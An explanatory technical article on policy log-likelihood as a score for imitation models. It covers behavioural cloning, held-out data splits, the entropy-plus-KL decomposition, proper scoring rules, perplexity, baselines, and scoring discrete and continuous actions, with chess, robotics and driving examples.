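# Policy log-likelihood as a measure of how well an imitation model reproduces recorded behaviour

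## Scoring an imitation model on recorded actions

Policy log-likelihood measures how well a model imitates recorded behaviour. An evaluator shows the model each situation from recordings of a person, animal or machine, and notes the probability the model gave to the action recorded next. The score is the average logarithm of these probabilities, and higher is better. When the actions are distinct options, such as legal chess moves, the highest possible score is zero, which a model reaches only by giving every recorded action a probability of 1.

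The measure comes from imitation learning, the part of machine learning that builds a system's behaviour from examples. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) names ALVINN, a late-1980s project at Carnegie Mellon University, as one of the field's earliest successes. ALVINN's neural network, tiny by present standards, had a single hidden layer of five units and turned camera images into driving actions.

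Chess is a convenient example because a game's record contains every position and move. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called Maia-3 on fast games from the website Lichess. Maia-3 takes a board position and both players' ratings, and outputs a probability for each move. It is meant to predict the move the player actually made, good or bad.

A policy is a rule like this, which gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. The probability that policy π gives to action a in situation s is usually written π(a|s). The demonstrator is the person, animal or program whose behaviour was recorded. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) prefer the word "teacher" to the more common "expert", and they note that a teacher need not have expert knowledge. Most Lichess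 players, for example, are of average skill, and Maia-3 has to imitate them too. An imitation model, or imitator, is a policy trained to act as the demonstrator did.

The simplest way to train an imitator is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, with the recorded situation as the input and the recorded action as the correct output. Osa and colleagues cite Bain and Sammut's work from the 1990s for the term. In the procedure described in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the programmer splits the recorded episodes into situation-action pairs and draws small random batches of them. For each batch, the programmer compares the imitator's output with the recorded actions and adjusts its parameters to reduce the mismatch, then repeats the process with a new batch.

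### From the probability of a game to the score

A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions in one episode. For a chess player it runs: first position s₁, move a₁, the position s₂ that the player faces after the opponent's reply, move a₂, and so on to the last move. Fox, Stoica and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, write down how such a sequence comes about. Chance or the rules fix the starting situation, the policy picks an action, the environment produces the next situation, and the last two steps repeat. The probability of the whole trajectory is the product of all these parts:

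P(trajectory) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × p(s₃|s₂,a₂) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which falls into three groups:

log P(trajectory) = log p(s₁) + Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + Σ log p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

Only the middle group contains the policy. In chess, the first term is zero because every game starts from the same position, and the last group describes how opponents reply. The recorded positions, moves and replies are the same whichever imitator is scored, so the first and last groups add the same constant to every imitator's total and don't affect the ranking. In the words of Fox and colleagues, "the dynamics factor out", leaving Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ).

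This is convenient in practice because a researcher can score an imitator on recordings without a model of the opponent, tyre grip or how a ball rolls. A researcher who also wants to learn the environment can fit a model of it separately. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the log-likelihood of a set of trajectories as one sum for the policy plus a separate sum for the transitions between situations.

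The derivation assumes that the policy has no memory, so each action depends only on the current situation. *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors* (Hsiao, Kuo and Sun, 2019) states this assumption explicitly. The assumption is doubtful for people, though. Monroe and colleagues point out that the rules of chess depend only on the present state of the game, but players form plans, which their earlier moves reveal. The network's predictions improved substantially when it was given the seven preceding positions, with no significant further gain from giving it 31. The formula still holds with this change, provided that s stands for everything the imitator receives, including the history.

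Totals grow with the amount of data, so a total over 1,000 games says little beside a total over 10. Dividing by the number of decisions gives the per-decision average:

policy log-likelihood = (1/N) × Σ log π(a|s), over all N recorded decisions

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The negative of the average is the log loss, for which lower is better.

### A worked example

Suppose a player castles, pushes a rook's pawn and recaptures a knight in three successive turns. Two imitation models, A and B, assign those moves the following probabilities.

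| Recorded move | Probability from A | Natural log | Probability from B | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castles | 0.60 | −0.511 | 0.70 | −0.357 |
| Pushes the rook's pawn | 0.20 | −1.609 | 0.02 | −3.912 |
| Recaptures the knight | 0.80 | −0.223 | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| Sum | | −2.343 | | −4.374 |
| Average per decision | | −0.781 | | −1.458 |

A scores −0.781 nats per decision and B scores −1.458. B assigned a higher probability than A to two of the three moves, but it scores much lower because it gave the pawn push only a 2% chance, which lowered its total log-likelihood by almost four nats.

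The example also shows that the environment terms cancel. A gave the three moves a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096, and B gave them 0.0126, so the sequence was about 7.6 times as probable under A. Including the opponent's two replies, with probabilities of, say, 0.3 and 0.1, multiplies both products by 0.03. They become 0.00288 and 0.000378, and the ratio is still 7.6.

Adding logarithms also keeps the result at a manageable size, whereas a product of many probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. At A's average, the moves in a 40-move game would already have a joint probability of about 3 in 100 trillion.

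### One quantity for training and for testing

Behavioural cloning of a probabilistic policy maximises this same quantity. The textbook chapter *Imitation Learning* defines the method as choosing the parameters that make the demonstrator's recorded actions most likely, and then replaces the product of probabilities with a sum of logarithms. Log-likelihood can therefore be used for both training and evaluation. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama, a large language model, on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. The training loss was the log loss on the human responses, which machine-learning papers usually call cross-entropy. The main result was also the log loss per response, measured on participants excluded from training. The trained model, Centaur,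 scored 0.44, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58.

That last condition matters because an imitator can get a high score on its own training data by memorising it. The simplest imitator in the textbook chapter is a table of counts, which gives each action the share of times that the demonstrator chose it in that exact situation. Most positions deep in a chess game occur in only one recorded game. In those positions, the table gives the recorded move a probability of 1 and scores zero, the highest possible score, when tested on the games used to build it. The table has no counts for a new position. In the chapter's example, a toy problem about driving a car up a hill, the imitator spreads its probability evenly over the actions in situations that the demonstrations never reached. With 20 legal moves, an even spread scores −3.0 nats per decision.

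Held-out data, also called validation data, are recordings that the researcher keeps out of training and uses only for scoring. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) shows that scores on training recordings can be misleading. Cowling trained four kinds of imitator to pick up a ball with a low-cost robot arm, using between 12 and 200 demonstrations, and compared how closely they fitted 12 demonstrations that all of them had trained on. Imitators trained on only those 12 fitted them best but did worst on the robot. One method, ACT, succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts after training on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after training on 100. Cowling measured errors in the arm's actions and each method's own training loss rather than log-likelihood, but log-likelihood on training recordings can mislead in the same way.

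Longer training can also lead a model to memorise its training data, so that it fits those data better but new data worse. Binz and colleagues found that longer training caused this overfitting, so they made only one pass through their data. Held-out recordings can reveal overfitting, but they become a less reliable test each time a researcher uses them to choose between versions of a model, because the chosen version may have scored best partly by luck on those recordings. A careful study therefore chooses a version using one held-out set and reports its score on another.

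### Splitting by episode or by person

Behavioural cloning breaks episodes into single pairs before training, but holding out a random tenth of those pairs makes the test unreliable for most recordings. Two video frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart on the same drive show nearly the same road and are paired with nearly the same steering angle. If one is in the training set and the other is in the held-out set, the imitator can score well by repeating the action it memorised from the training frame. *FLINT* (2026), which describes a system for judging which ground a vehicle can cross, gives this as the reason for keeping all frames from each of its 49 recorded off-road runs in the same set.

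Each recording also has features of its own, such as the weather, the traffic or a sensor's quirks. *TEMPEST* (Musgrove, Powers and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these can affect a score. Four models identified which of ten people was driving from signals such as steering and braking. With a random split, all four exceeded 99% accuracy. With whole drives held out, accuracy fell to between 17% and 66%. Recognising a driver probably benefits more from these features than predicting the driver's next action does, so the size of the drop may not carry over to imitation models. But a random split will leak information from the training data into the test data in any recording whose neighbouring moments resemble one another.

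A random split can also understate error when it puts records from the same person in both the training and test sets. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to recognise activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. With data from two people, the error rate was 2% under a random split of the records, but 27% when the classifier was trained on one person and tested on the other. With data from 30 people, the error rate on people left out of training fell to between 7% and 9%, still well above the random split's.

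Saeb and colleagues conclude that the right way to split the data depends on how the model will be used. A model meant to predict new people should be tested on people absent from training, while one that will keep predicting the same person should be trained on that person's earlier records and tested on the later ones. Binz and colleagues wanted Centaur to predict new people, so they held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment. *VISTA-DZ* (2026), which predicts what drivers do as they approach a changing traffic light, trained on 19 drivers and tested on the twentieth, repeating this until each driver had been left out. Accuracy averaged 90% but was only 66% for one driver, a difference that splitting the data by frame would have hidden.

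Sometimes even whole episodes overlap. Thousands of chess games open with the same moves, so a held-out game may begin exactly like one in the training set. Monroe and colleagues trained on games from 2023 to 2025 and tested on positions from 2022, excluding each test game's first ten moves because a model can easily memorise them.

### Recorded histories and own runs

When scoring an imitator on held-out recordings, the evaluator gives it the recorded history before each move, regardless of what it predicted earlier. This is called scoring on recorded histories, or "teacher forcing", and it is not obvious from the formula. In a chess game, for example, the imitator might give most of its probability at move 19 to a blunder that would lose the queen. Its score for move 19 suffers, but at move 20 it still receives the position that the human players reached, with the queen on the board.

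When the imitator acts on its own, its actions determine what it faces next. If it blunders its queen in chess, it has to carry on from a position that its demonstrator might never have reached. The environment terms, which dropped out of the comparison on recordings, now matter because where each action leads depends on them. Small errors can compound. The textbook chapter gives the example of a racing driver who never drifts onto the grass, so a model trained on this driver's laps has no examples of how to get back onto the track.

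The literature doesn't name the two procedures consistently, so readers have to check what "open-loop" and "closed-loop" mean in each paper. Binz and colleagues let Centaur respond to its own earlier choices and call that an "open-loop" simulation. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of robots that play chess, uses "open-loop" for errors measured against recordings, and many robotics papers use "closed-loop" for a run in which the model responds to the results of its own actions.

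### Prediction, competence and resemblance

People who quote a log-likelihood may want it to stand for prediction, for competence at the task, or for resemblance of behaviour.

The score directly measures how well the imitator predicts the demonstrator's next action, given everything the demonstrator has done so far. This may be enough for a psychologist comparing theories of choice, or for a car that must predict what the driver ahead will do in the next second. The score can also help identify the demonstrator. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) built seven models, one for each band of playing strength, and scored each on games from all seven bands, where ideally each model predicts its own band best.

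Competence means succeeding at the task when the model acts on its own, such as by winning the game or putting the ball in the basket. How well likelihood indicates competence depends partly on the demonstrator's skill, because a faithful imitator of a weak chess player should lose many games. Monroe and colleagues treat predicting people and playing well as separate goals. They used one network design for both, but trained it on human games for the first and on a chess engine's games against itself for the second. Even with skilled demonstrators, likelihood is not enough on its own. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, says that developers must complement validation loss with full runs of the task. Gavenski and colleagues class prediction accuracy among "model metrics", which measure the learning procedure, and hold that these metrics provide no useful information about performance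 in the task.

Resemblance concerns the pattern of behaviour over whole episodes, such as whether the imitator takes risks as often as the demonstrator, makes the same kinds of mistake and varies as much from one game to the next. Researchers may test it by asking human judges to tell recordings of the imitator from recordings of people, a form of Turing test that Gavenski and colleagues describe as valuable but costly. Binz and colleagues instead had Centaur complete three experiments on its own and compared the spread of its behaviour with that of the human participants. They consider this a much stronger test than predicting the next response.

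## What a log-likelihood value means

Centaur's log loss of 0.44 per response is hard to judge on its own. People often choose differently when they face the same situation again, so part of the loss comes from the participants' inconsistency, and no model could eliminate it.

Suppose a demonstrator comes to the same fork many times and goes left 70% of the time, and nothing in the situation helps predict which way it will go. Three imitators assign probabilities of 70%, 50% and 90% to going left.

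| Imitator (left/right) | Loss when the demonstrator goes left | Loss when it goes right | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90/10 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |

The last column weights the two losses by 0.7 and 0.3. The 90/10 model correctly favours left and has the same 70% accuracy as the 70/30 model, yet it scores below a coin flip. Its loss is 0.251 nats lower than the 70/30 model's on each left turn but 1.099 nats higher on each right turn, and right turns are common enough for the increase to outweigh the reduction. Any imitator that gives left a probability above about 86% scores below a coin flip here.

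Even the 70/30 model, which has the demonstrator's exact odds, loses 0.611 nats per decision. No model can expect to lose less.

### Entropy plus KL divergence

Let p(a|s) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in situation s, and π(a|s) the imitator's probability, as before. The imitator loses −log π(a|s) whenever the demonstrator takes action a, so its expected loss in that situation is −Σ p(a|s) log π(a|s). Adding and subtracting log p(a|s) inside the sum splits it in two:

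−Σ p(a|s) log π(a|s) = −Σ p(a|s) log p(a|s) + Σ p(a|s) log [p(a|s)/π(a|s)]

The first term on the right is the demonstrator's entropy, the average unpredictability of its choices. The second is the KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator, the extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities. Averaging over the recorded situations gives:

expected log loss = demonstrator's entropy + KL divergence

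The entropy at the fork is 0.611 nats. The coin flip adds a divergence of 0.082 nats, and the 90/10 model adds 0.154. The divergence depends on the order of the two policies, so swapping demonstrator and imitator would change the 90/10 model's divergence to 0.116.

The KL divergence is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = π/p gives Σ p ln(π/p) ≤ Σ (π − p) ≤ 0, and the left-hand side is the negative of the divergence. The divergence is therefore zero only if the imitator gives every action the same probability as the demonstrator does. So the best expected log-likelihood is the negative of the demonstrator's entropy, and it can be zero only if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation.

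Researchers rarely know the demonstrator's probabilities, so they can't tell how much of a log loss is entropy and how much is KL divergence. A log loss of 0.9 could come from a perfect imitation of an erratic player or a poor imitation of a steady one. But when two imitators predict the same data, the entropy cancels, and the difference in their expected log loss is exactly the difference in their KL divergence, as Wang and Yang (2026) point out in *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training*. Centaur's 0.44 and the original Llama's 0.58 came from the same participants, so the extra training cut the divergence by about 0.14 nats per response, whatever the participants' entropy was. We can't tell from those two values how much divergence remains.

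These results hold in expectation, but small test sets can reverse a ranking. If the demonstrator passes the fork only ten times, the coin flip scores higher than the 70/30 model whenever the demonstrator turns left six times or fewer, which happens 35% of the time. With 100 decisions, the chance that the coin flip scores higher falls to about 2%.

The divergence also adds up over an episode. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives the same relation for whole trajectories. If the demonstrator's entropy is finite, a policy's excess loss over the best policy in its class equals the difference between the two policies' trajectory-level KL divergences. A divergence of 0.05 nats per move comes to 2 nats over 40 moves, which means the demonstrator's policy would give a typical game about seven times the probability that the imitator gives it.

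The entropy depends on what information the imitator receives. Suppose the demonstrator turns left at every green light and right at every red one, and 70% of the lights are green. An imitator that receives the light's colour as input can reach a log loss of zero, while one that doesn't can't get below 0.611. Wang and Yang separate the loss that comes from discarding information before prediction from the mismatch that remains given what the imitator keeps. Enlarging the part of the network that outputs actions can reduce only the mismatch. Giving the model more information can reduce the other loss, as when Maia-3 improved after receiving the preceding positions.

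### Why the true probabilities score best

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if forecasters can't expect a better score than they get by reporting their true beliefs, and strictly proper if they expect a worse score from any other report. The logarithmic score is strictly proper because misreporting lowers the expected score by the KL divergence between the believed and reported probabilities, which is zero only when they match.

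Gneiting and Raftery trace both the logarithmic score and the idea of propriety to I. J. Good. His *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992) proposed a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately and mentioned a connection with information theory. The sign of the score is a convention. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that Gneiting and Raftery treat higher values as better, whereas most of the more recent literature minimises the score.

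Averaging the probabilities given to the recorded actions, without taking logarithms, does not give a proper score. At the fork, the 70/30 model would get 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, the 90/10 model 0.66, and a model certain of left 0.70, so training on this score would push an imitator towards certainty. Accuracy is proper but not strictly so, because it gives the 70/30 and 90/10 models the same score.

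Other scoring rules are also strictly proper, such as the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. The logarithmic score uses only the probability of the action that was taken. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result by José Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, any proper rule with this property is the logarithm, up to a scaling factor and a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. They add that the property is open to debate, since such a score ignores how close a miss was. A steering model that puts its probability one degree away from the recorded angle may score no better than one that puts it thirty degrees away.

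Strict propriety also guarantees only that the true distribution ranks first. Wrong models rank by their KL divergence from it, which puts the coin flip above the 90/10 model, even though someone who only wants to know which turn is more likely would prefer the latter.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss. A model that spreads its probability evenly over five moves has a perplexity of 5, so perplexity can be read as an effective number of equally likely options. It also equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the recorded actions.

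*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports perplexity and accuracy for earlier members of the Maia family. Maia is a set of separate networks for different playing strengths, Maia-2 is one network for all strengths, and Maia4All adapts Maia-2 to an individual player. The log losses below are the logarithms of the reported perplexities.

| Model | Accuracy | Perplexity | Log loss (nats per move) |
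|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.3% | 5.45 | 1.70 |
| Maia-2 | 51.5% | 4.53 | 1.51 |
| Maia4All, after 20 games by the player | 53.2% | 4.30 | 1.46 |

Maia-2 guesses the move correctly only slightly more often than Maia, but its perplexity is lower by almost one option. Most of its gain must therefore come from how it distributes probability rather than better first guesses. Misplaced confidence raises perplexity, so Tang and colleagues are only partly right to describe it as reflecting the model's confidence. The 90/10 model at the fork is more confident than the 70/30 model, yet its perplexity is higher, at 2.15 against 1.84. With only two options, a perplexity above 2 means that the model does worse than an even spread.

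### Near-zero probabilities

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so one recorded action to which the imitator assigned zero probability makes the average log-likelihood minus infinity. Very small probabilities can also change the average substantially. If a person played a move to which the imitator assigned a probability of one in a billion, the loss for that move would be 20.7 nats. If that happened in one position out of a hundred, it would add 0.21 nats to the average loss, more than the gap between Maia and Maia-2.

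There is a case for an unbounded penalty, since a model that rules out things people do is wrong about them in a way that may matter. But recordings also contain mouse slips and logging errors, and under such a penalty a few of these can decide a comparison. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020), a guide to using neural networks as models of human behaviour, notes that lapses of attention and motor errors make people's responses more variable and may be of no interest to the researcher.

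The usual way to limit the loss on a single response is to set a probability floor. In *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies* (2018), a study of how people perceive their own motion, every main model includes a lapse rate, the chance that a participant responds at random. With two possible responses, neither can have a probability below half the lapse rate. At the average fitted lapse rate of 0.01, the floor is 0.005 and the loss on any response is at most 5.3 nats.

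With more options, an evaluator can likewise mix 99% of the imitator's probabilities with 1% of an even spread. With 20 legal moves, this caps the loss at 7.6 nats and raises the loss on any decision by at most 0.01 nats. The mixed probabilities still add up to 1. If the evaluator instead raised every probability below 0.001 to 0.001 and left the others alone, an imitator certain of one move out of 20 would have probabilities totalling 1.019, and the score would no longer be proper. The size of the floor can change a ranking, so it should be the same for every model and fixed before the test.

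### Baselines

The simplest baseline is a uniform model, which gives every available action the same probability. Its loss per action is the logarithm of the number of available actions. This baseline is easy to beat when some actions are much more common than others. A stronger one ignores the situation and gives each action a probability equal to its overall share of the training data. Weather forecasters call this climatology. Gneiting and Raftery's example is a forecast of Seattle's maximum temperature on 4 July based on past temperatures for that date. For recordings made many times a second, the baseline to beat is usually "repeat the last action". It must give repetition a probability below 1, because otherwise its loss would be infinite the first time the action changed.

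The baselines can differ greatly. Suppose a car records ten times a second whether the driver is braking. The brake is on 5% of the time, and 99% of entries match the previous one.

| Baseline | Log loss per entry |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.693 |
| Action frequencies (5% braking) | 0.199 |
| Repeat the last action with probability 0.99 | 0.056 |

An imitator with a log loss of 0.10 does much better than the first two baselines, but it predicts this driver's braking less well than a rule that copies the previous entry.

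A skill score expresses such a comparison as a fraction: the imitator's gain over the baseline, divided by the gain that an ideal forecast would make. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the ideal is typically a forecast that was certain of whatever happened, which has a log-likelihood of zero. The formula then becomes

pseudo-R² = 1 − (imitator's log loss / baseline's log loss)

Pseudo-R² is 0 for the baseline, 1 for a model that assigns probability 1 to every recorded action, and negative for any model worse than the baseline. The braking imitator's pseudo-R² is 0.86 against the uniform model, 0.50 against action frequencies and −0.79 against a model that repeats the previous action, so the number means little unless the researcher names the baseline.

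This rescaling does not change how imitators rank on a fixed test set. However, Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, because the denominator also depends on the outcomes. Averaging the pseudo-R² of many small test sets, such as one per player, could therefore favour a model with the wrong probabilities. Pooling the decisions before taking the ratio reduces this problem.

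### Estimating the best achievable score

Pseudo-R² reaches 100% only if the model assigns probability 1 to every recorded action, which no model can be expected to do when the demonstrator is unpredictable. At the fork, the 70/30 model can't be improved, yet its pseudo-R² against a coin flip is only 12%. A fairer scale would put 100% at the demonstrator's entropy, but that requires estimating the entropy.

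Repeated choices in identical situations provide an estimate of the demonstrator's entropy. If a demonstrator has met a situation 1,000 times and gone left 700 times, the entropy there is close to 0.611 nats. With few repeats, the estimate is too low on average. A single choice gives a share of 100% and an estimated entropy of zero, and two choices in this situation give an average estimate of 0.29 nats. An entropy estimate that is too low sets the target log-likelihood too high and makes the imitator look worse than it is.

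The motion study used an estimator meant to correct this bias. Participants felt themselves move while watching a moving scene. In one task they judged whether the two motions had a common cause, and in the other whether they had moved left or right. The researchers scored each model on responses left out of the fitting, using a scale from 0% for a coin flip to 100% for the estimated entropy. In the common-cause task, good models reached about 76%, and a model that gave the same probabilities on every trial reached 14%. In the left/right task, the figures were 97% and 0.3%. Although 97% leaves almost nothing more to predict, models built on three different decision strategies all scored about that high, so the score did not identify how people made the decision.

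Economists use a related measure called completeness, on which a baseline model scores zero. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) calculates it for models of choices between two options. For lotteries and for choices between earlier and later payments, the baseline always predicts the average choice rate. For options with several attributes, the baseline is a fitted choice model, which is harder to beat, so completeness figures for the two kinds of problem are measured from different zero points.

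Most chess positions after the opening never recur, so a researcher has few repeats to count. Grouping similar positions gives more repeats, but the estimate then reflects differences between the positions as well as the player's inconsistency. A model that can distinguish the positions can therefore score above the estimated ceiling. Pooling different players' moves in the same position causes the same problem if the model is given the player's identity.

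Without repeats, the entropy can still be bounded from above using the imitation models. Since the KL divergence can't be negative, the entropy is no higher than the expected log loss of the best model so far. The best version of Maia4All, given about 2,500 games by each player, reached a perplexity of 4.19, so the entropy of those players' moves, given the position and the player, is at most about 1.43 nats, apart from sampling error. It could be much lower, though Tang and colleagues argue that it can't be close to zero for amateurs, since even the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position. The log-likelihood of a large, well-trained network can serve as a provisional ceiling for simpler models, but a better network may later raise it.

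### Comparing scores across datasets

Maia-2's perplexity was 4.79 on players rated up to 1600 and 4.19 on those rated over 2000. Stronger players may be more predictable, or Maia-2 may imitate them better, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Gneiting and Raftery give the same warning about weather forecasts, since some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others.

Wang and Yang constructed an example in which they kept the imitator's and the demonstrator's behaviour in each situation fixed and changed only how often each situation came up. The KL divergence rose by 0.042 nats, so the imitation was worse on the new mix, but the log loss improved, falling by 0.065 nats. It fell because the new mix contained more situations in which the demonstrator was predictable, which lowered the entropy by 0.107 nats.

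The log-likelihood also depends on which actions are counted as possible. If a third of the decisions in a game have only one legal move, including them lowers the average log loss from 0.9 to 0.6. Dividing an action into finer categories raises the loss. If a new log distinguishes two kinds of left turn that the demonstrator chooses between with equal probability, the loss on every left turn rises by 0.693 nats, even though neither the demonstrator nor the imitator has changed.

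Differences in time step can be the most misleading. Suppose the car's log samples the brake 100 times a second instead of ten, and the driver changes pedal as often as before. Repeating the last action is now right 99.9% of the time, and the loss per entry falls from 0.056 to 0.008. But the total over a minute rises from 34 to 47 nats, because the baseline has to predict the moment of each change more precisely. Wang and Yang therefore require the units of action and the length of time covered by each prediction to match before comparing two scores.

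Holding the data fixed avoids these problems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing language models from different developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI published results for 13 of its models on one held-out dataset drawn from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a trend to these results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and found that the log loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Every model predicted the same code, so the code's entropy cancels from the differences and each fall is entirely a reduction in KL divergence.

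## Computing the score for different kinds of action and model

Two models' scores on the same data are comparable only if both models assign probability to the same kind of thing. A chess network gives a probability for every move, a robot policy may output six joint angles, and a language model writes text from which software extracts an action. Each needs its own way of calculating log π(a|s).

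### Discrete choices

A network that chooses among distinct options usually outputs one number z per option, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(zₐ) / Σ exp(z_b), summed over all options b

The evaluator only has to read the recorded action's probability, but two settings can change it. The first is the set of actions whose probabilities must sum to one. If a chess network puts 10% of its probability on illegal moves, removing them and rescaling the rest raises the score of every legal move by 0.105 nats. The second is the temperature, which many systems divide the logits by before choosing an action. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes probabilities of 70% and 30% to 84% and 16%. The evaluator should use the same settings the imitator will use when it acts, because otherwise the score describes a different policy.

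### Actions with several parts

A driver steers and works the pedals at the same moment. As with the moves of a game, the logarithms of the parts add up, provided that each part is conditioned on the earlier ones:

log π(a|s) = log π(a¹|s) + log π(a²|s, a¹) + log π(a³|s, a¹, a²) + …

DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) used this form to imitate people playing in a virtual room of toys. Fifteen times a second, the policy chooses whether and where to move its gaze, then whether to press a key and which one, and whether to grab. Each choice depends on the earlier ones. People left most of these controls unused most of the time, so a single total score mainly reflects how well the policy predicts inaction. Separate scores for each part would show whether it also predicts the rarer movements.

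Treating the parts of an action as independent lowers the likelihood when they are related. Suppose a driver brakes and goes straight half the time, and turns without braking the other half. A policy that conditions steering on braking can give each combination a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693 nats. A policy that treats them as independent does best by giving each combination 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a loss of 1.386 nats. When this second policy drives, half of its actions will be combinations the driver never used.

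Many robot policies output a chunk, meaning the actions for several time steps at once. If the policy generates the chunk token by token, as a language model generates text, the chunk's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which *CrossVLA* (2026) calls the "standard token-level sum". The policy predicts the later steps of a chunk without seeing what happened during the earlier ones. A policy that receives a new camera image at every step has more information, so its total log-likelihood over the same steps measures an easier prediction.

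### Binned movements

A mouse movement can take any value in a range, but a designer can divide the range into bins and treat each bin as an option. The DeepMind policy divides the range of gaze movements into nine squares, picks one, and divides it in the same way until the squares are small enough. Im, Kwak and Branson (2020), in *Evaluation metrics for behaviour modeling*, divided each of eight features of a fruit fly's movement into 51 bins and trained their neural networks on the sum of the eight log losses.

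If the bins are narrow, the probability of a bin is roughly its width w times the probability density there, which is the probability per unit of movement:

log P(bin) ≈ log density + log w

Halving the bin width lowers the score by about 0.693 nats per feature, or about 5.5 nats per time step with eight features. A single bin covering the whole range gives every model a perfect score of zero.

Subtracting log w puts models with different bin widths on a common scale. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.20 to the two-degree bin containing the recorded steering angle, and another gives 0.12 to a one-degree bin containing the same angle. The first has the higher raw score, −1.61 against −2.12, but it gave the angle a probability of 0.10 per degree and the second gave it 0.12, so the second predicted the angle better.

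### Continuous actions

A policy can also output a smooth distribution over all possible values. Any exact value then has a probability of zero, so the evaluator scores the density instead. For a Gaussian, or bell curve, with centre μ and spread σ, the score is

log π(a|s) = −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) − ½ ln(2πσ²)

Suppose a policy predicts a gripper's movement as a Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of 1 cm, and the recorded movement lands exactly on the centre. Measured in metres, σ is 0.01, the density is 39.9 per metre and the score is +3.69 nats. Measured in centimetres, σ is 1, the density is 0.399 per centimetre and the score is −0.92 nats. The difference is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, for each dimension, so the score for a position in three dimensions shifts by 13.8 nats. Training software often rescales actions to a standard range, which also changes the units and so shifts the score.

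A density can exceed 1, so the score can be positive, and zero is no longer the maximum. The difference between two models' scores is still a valid comparison if both use the same units, but ratios are no longer meaningful. Suppose an imitator has a log loss of −3.0 in metres and its baseline has −1.5. The imitator is better, yet its pseudo-R² is −1. In centimetres, the losses become 1.61 and 3.11, and the pseudo-R² is 0.48.

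Narrowing the spread can also inflate the score without limit. Robots often stand still. Suppose 10% of the recorded movements are exactly zero. A policy can then put a tenth of its probability in a narrow spike at zero. Each time the spike becomes ten times narrower, the log-density of those recordings rises by 2.3 nats and the average score by 0.23, even though the policy gets no better at predicting when the robot will stand still. Setting a minimum spread, no finer than the precision of the recordings, prevents this, as does scoring "no movement" as a separate discrete option.

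A single Gaussian also fits poorly when a demonstrator has two ways of doing something. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right equally often, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m on each side. The best single Gaussian is centred on the obstacle and has an average log-likelihood of −1.42 nats. A mixture of two Gaussians, whose density is a weighted sum of the two Gaussian densities, averages +0.19 nats.

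Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, check whether recorded actions have several modes by fitting a mixture and comparing its log loss with that of its most heavily weighted component alone. They also warn that raw log-densities vary in scale between situations and datasets. Their method chooses among candidate actions partly by log-density, so it first standardises the values within each situation.

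### Squared and absolute error

Many policies output a single action and are trained to minimise its distance from the recorded one. Such a policy has no likelihood until someone chooses a distribution around its output. With a Gaussian of fixed spread, the log loss from the formula above is

(a − μ)²/(2σ²) + constant

so minimising the squared error is the same as maximising the likelihood. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, with density exp(−|a − μ|/b)/(2b). Its log loss is

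|a − μ|/b + ln(2b)

With b fixed, this is the absolute error, apart from scaling and a constant. ACT, one of the robot policies that Cowling tested, trains mainly on absolute error, so its training amounts to fitting a Laplace distribution with the same spread in every situation.

The choice between squared and absolute error matters when a demonstrator's actions vary. Squared error favours predicting the mean of the recorded actions and absolute error favours predicting the median, so the two can rank policies differently. Neither reflects that some situations are less predictable than others, because both use the same spread for every situation.

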